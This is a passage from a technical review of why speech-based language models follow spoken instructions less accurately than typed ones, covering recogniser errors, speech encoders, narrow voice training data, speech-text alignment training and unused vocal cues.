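The results were different for repeated sounds. The stronger language model improved results by 9 or 10 points, and Wav2Vec did better than Whisper, even though Whisper makes fewer errors on ordinary speech. Wav2Vec may have written down the stutters roughly as they sounded, which let the language model repair them, while Whisper may have turned them into real but wrong words.

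In the last condition, neither swap made any difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lose information from the beginning of a long input. But these recordings last about 95 seconds, so a transcript would be a few hundred words at most, and GPT-4o can handle far longer texts. When accuracy halves in all four combinations, the tester should first check for a shared cause, such as a fault in the recordings.

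Liu and colleagues also tested 22 end-to-end models. On average, these kept 82% of their accuracy across nine types of disfluency and interference, while a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 95%. Kimi-Audio kept 98%, but the cascade still answered more disfluent questions correctly because its initial accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 45.5% for Kimi-Audio. The averages also obscure a large drop in one condition. GPT-4o's audio model kept only 20% of its accuracy in white noise, but at least 94% in every other condition. The cascade, which uses the ordinary GPT-4o, kept 94% in white noise.

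### Misheard words and the speech encoder

Several explanations for these losses have some evidence behind them. Some of this evidence is causal, because researchers changed one thing and the score changed. The rest is only correlational, because they compared finished models that differ in many ways or found information inside a model without altering it.

The causal evidence is strongest for misheard words. In addition to the recogniser swap by Liu and colleagues, Billa found that erasing text-related information inside two end-to-end models brought their accuracy close to zero. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o insert mispronunciations into open-ended questions, such as "phenomemon" for "phenomenon", and a synthesiser read the questions aloud. Ratings of the answers fell by 20% on average (14% for the cascade and 34% for VITA), compared with 3% for grammatical mistakes. All of this evidence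 comes from question answering or classification, but instructions with constraints should be at least as sensitive, since one wrong letter or number can change the constraint.

Misheard words can't be the whole explanation, though. DiVA and LLaMA-Omni use the same Whisper encoder as the cascades, yet they lost 34 and 35 points between typed and spoken IFEval requests. Very large losses can evidently occur after the encoder, even when it preserves the words well enough for accurate transcription.

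The encoder may matter more for unusual voices than for calm ones. VITA handled accents, high-pitched speech and children's voices worse than the other models did, and it was the only model in those tests without an encoder from the Whisper family. Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoder explains the difference. That's reasonable, but VITA also has a different language model and different training, so its results alone can't show that the encoder is the cause.

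Liu and colleagues make a similar argument from models built on Qwen2.5-7B. Kimi-Audio, whose encoder is based on a large version of Whisper, kept 98% of its accuracy on disfluent speech, while MiniCPM-o, which uses a medium version, kept 91%. But in the same results, LLaMA-Omni2-7B also uses the large version and kept only 80%. Training the same model twice with different encoders, then comparing the drops for each voice, would test whether the encoder is the cause.

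### Narrow training data

A model trained on a narrow range of voices may fail on others. Wang and colleagues synthesised 301,540 hours of speech to train InSerter, using 10,000 different voices. They chose the voices partly by word error rate, presumably keeping those that a recogniser transcribed well. Such a filter would tend to remove strong regional accents, which might partly explain why InSerter did so badly with the Wu and Shanxi voices. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model without the filter.

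There is better evidence that adding the missing voices to the training data helps. The fine-tuning on British-accented banking requests was an intervention, and it narrowed the gaps between accent groups, although the recognisers may also have learned banking vocabulary from it.

A model's training can depend heavily on particular voices. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to suit their replies to the speaker's age, gender or emotion. The gender training used 19 synthetic voices from Google. With those voices, 96.5% of Kimi-Audio's replies suited the speaker, but when two other synthesisers read the same test questions, the figure fell to 68.5% and 75.0%. Qwen2.5-Omni's figure fell much less, to 90–92%. The study tested adaptation to the speaker rather than constraint following, but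 any model trained on a few synthetic voices could have the same weakness, and testing it with the same synthesiser would hide the problem.

### Weak alignment of speech with text

A language model learns to follow instructions mostly from text. It can apply that ability to speech only if a spoken sentence has much the same effect inside the model as the written one. Researchers call this similarity alignment between speech and text. Poor alignment could explain why DiVA and Megrez followed typed requests so much better than spoken ones.

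InSerter's training method is meant to improve the alignment between speech and text by mixing them within a single passage. Wang and colleagues take text, choose some stretches at random and replace them with synthetic speech. In a sentence such as "We picked the ripe plums before lunch and ate them by the river", the model might receive "We picked the ripe plums" as speech and then have to predict the written words "before lunch". To do that well, it has to treat spoken words like written ones. The model is never trained to predict the speech itself.

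These mixed passages made up 40% of the main training data. Another 30% was speech tasks, such as transcription, and the remaining 30% was ordinary text. The model then learned to hold conversations from about 20,000 examples.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2-Audio, each with the same total amount of data in the main training stage. The scores are prompt-level accuracy on the English requests in the standard voice.

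| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| No mixed passages | 23.40 |
| No mixed passages, but trained to match its replies to typed text (as DiVA was) | 26.81 |
| No mixed passages, but trained to continue spoken text as it would written text (as BLSP was) | 28.20 |
| Mixed passages, switching between whole sentences | 31.08 |
| Mixed passages, switching within sentences | 36.56 |
| Switching within sentences, plus BLSP's method | 39.75 |

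This is causal evidence that the training method affects how well a model follows spoken instructions. On its own, switching between speech and text within sentences added 13 points to the baseline. Speech originally scored 23.3% lower than text on individual constraints met, and the final version narrowed that gap to 1.3%. InSerter's text score is still modest, and DiVA followed far more typed requests. A model with DiVA's text ability and InSerter's small drop from text to speech would score about 63% on calm speech.

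Wang and colleagues tested these versions only with the standard voice, so the experiment doesn't show whether better alignment protects a model against unusual voices. InSerter had the largest drops in the accent comparison, perhaps because it started with the highest scores. Testing the same versions with the Nigerian or Wu voice would show whether those that lose less from text to speech also lose less when the voice changes.

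*Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) suggests that a model that aligns speech closely with text may still react to tone, such as an angry voice. A closely aligned model classified emotions in real recordings and in synthetic copies of the same voices with the emotion removed. With the real recordings, it gave more weight to the parts of the speech where the emotion was audible. However, the weight that a model gives to part of its input doesn't prove that this part determined the answer.

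### Voice cues that a model doesn't use

The last explanation is that information enters the model but never reaches the reply. Unlike the others, this explanation can't account for a drop in the instruction-following rate, because a cue that doesn't affect the reply can't lower the rate. It can explain why an assistant fails to comfort a sad user, or why a frustrated voice makes no difference to its score, as in VoxAffect, where probes found traces of frustration that didn't show in the models' answers.

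Koduru and colleagues found large differences between two models with nearly identical encoders. When asked to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of whispers, while Qwen2-Audio recognised 1%. Qwen2-Audio and a third model, Chroma, based their descriptions almost entirely on the words. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing.

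The researchers attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better hearing to its training in producing speech, which encourages a model to retain information about how speech sounds. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing finished models, which also differ in the projector between the encoder and the language model. In their one intervention, the researchers retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to emphasise style over content, but the model relied on the words about as much as before. The failure of this repair does not establish where the fault lies.

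Studies of the same model can disagree about how many layers retain information about the speaker's voice. Yang and colleagues could predict a speaker's age, gender or emotion fairly well from the first seven layers of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model, but accuracy fell at the eighth and approached chance by the end. Koduru and colleagues could still identify the speaking style with 74% accuracy in the last layer. Whispering and laughing are easier to detect than most emotions, and the classifiers were trained on different amounts of data, which may explain the difference. If a classifier can't find a cue, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

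Some models can detect a difference between voices but fail to infer the speaker's state from it. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), Gemini models and Qwen3-Omni compared pairs of clips on cues such as loudness and pitch. They were right 72–100% of the time on most cues, but they couldn't judge from a voice whether the speaker was in pain. Weaker models failed even the simple comparisons. Qwen2.5-Omni couldn't identify which of two exaggerated clips had the higher pitch, although a probe could partly recover the pitch from its final layers.

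*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests decisions that should depend on how the user sounds. Systems that detected the relevant cue had 3.2 times the odds of acting correctly (95% interval 2.6 to 4.0) as those that missed it, but only 44% of detected cues led to the right action. More pronounced delivery raised the detection rate from 51% to 67% but did not improve the actions. These figures are correlational, since a system that detects cues better may also be better in other ways. When the researchers adjusted for differences between systems, the odds ratio fell to 2.1.

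Changing the prompt is a simple causal test of whether a model could use a cue that it normally ignores. On EchoMind, Zhou and colleagues found that seven of 12 models reflected the user's voice best in their replies when the prompt told them to pay attention to it. At least some of the vocal information missing from those models' other replies was therefore available to them. Other models did best with no prompt at all.

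Hsu and colleagues altered the signal between the encoder and the language model. Their design represents each short piece of audio as a mixture of 16 entries from the language model's vocabulary, most of which are unrelated to the words spoken. When they shuffled the pieces, the word error rate for transcription rose from 4% to 188% (it can exceed 100% because added words count as errors). Emotion recognition fell from 84% to 52%, still well above the 24% that a model would get by always choosing the most common emotion. The model evidently needs the order of the pieces to recover words but can recognize emotion partly from which vocabulary entries appear.

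These effects are causal for that one model. They also suggest a way tone could interfere with instructions. Emotion and words share the same vocabulary entries, so a change in one might disturb the other. Hsu and colleagues measured transcription and emotion recognition, so whether this happens with spoken instructions is untested.

In the strongest intervention, Yang and colleagues retrained the first 15 of the language model's 28 layers on pairs of recordings with the same words but contrasting speakers, such as a child and an adult, each with a suitable reply. One test used requests that were not in the training data and that are safe for adults but risky for children, such as how to fix a broken lamp. After the retraining, suitable replies to a child's voice, such as suggesting an adult's help, rose from 7% to 97% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% for Kimi-Audio.

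Retraining only the later layers worked much less well for Qwen2.5-Omni and hardly at all for Kimi-Audio. So training the earlier layers is enough to make these models use the voice, but this doesn't prove that those layers caused the models to ignore it before.

Emotion was harder than age. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every reply suited the speaker's emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 0.02 to 0.50 with training. The training also lowered the models' general scores on VoiceBench by about one point. Yang and colleagues report no separate result for instructions with constraints, so a model trained to respond to anger might follow an angry user's instructions less reliably than one without that training.
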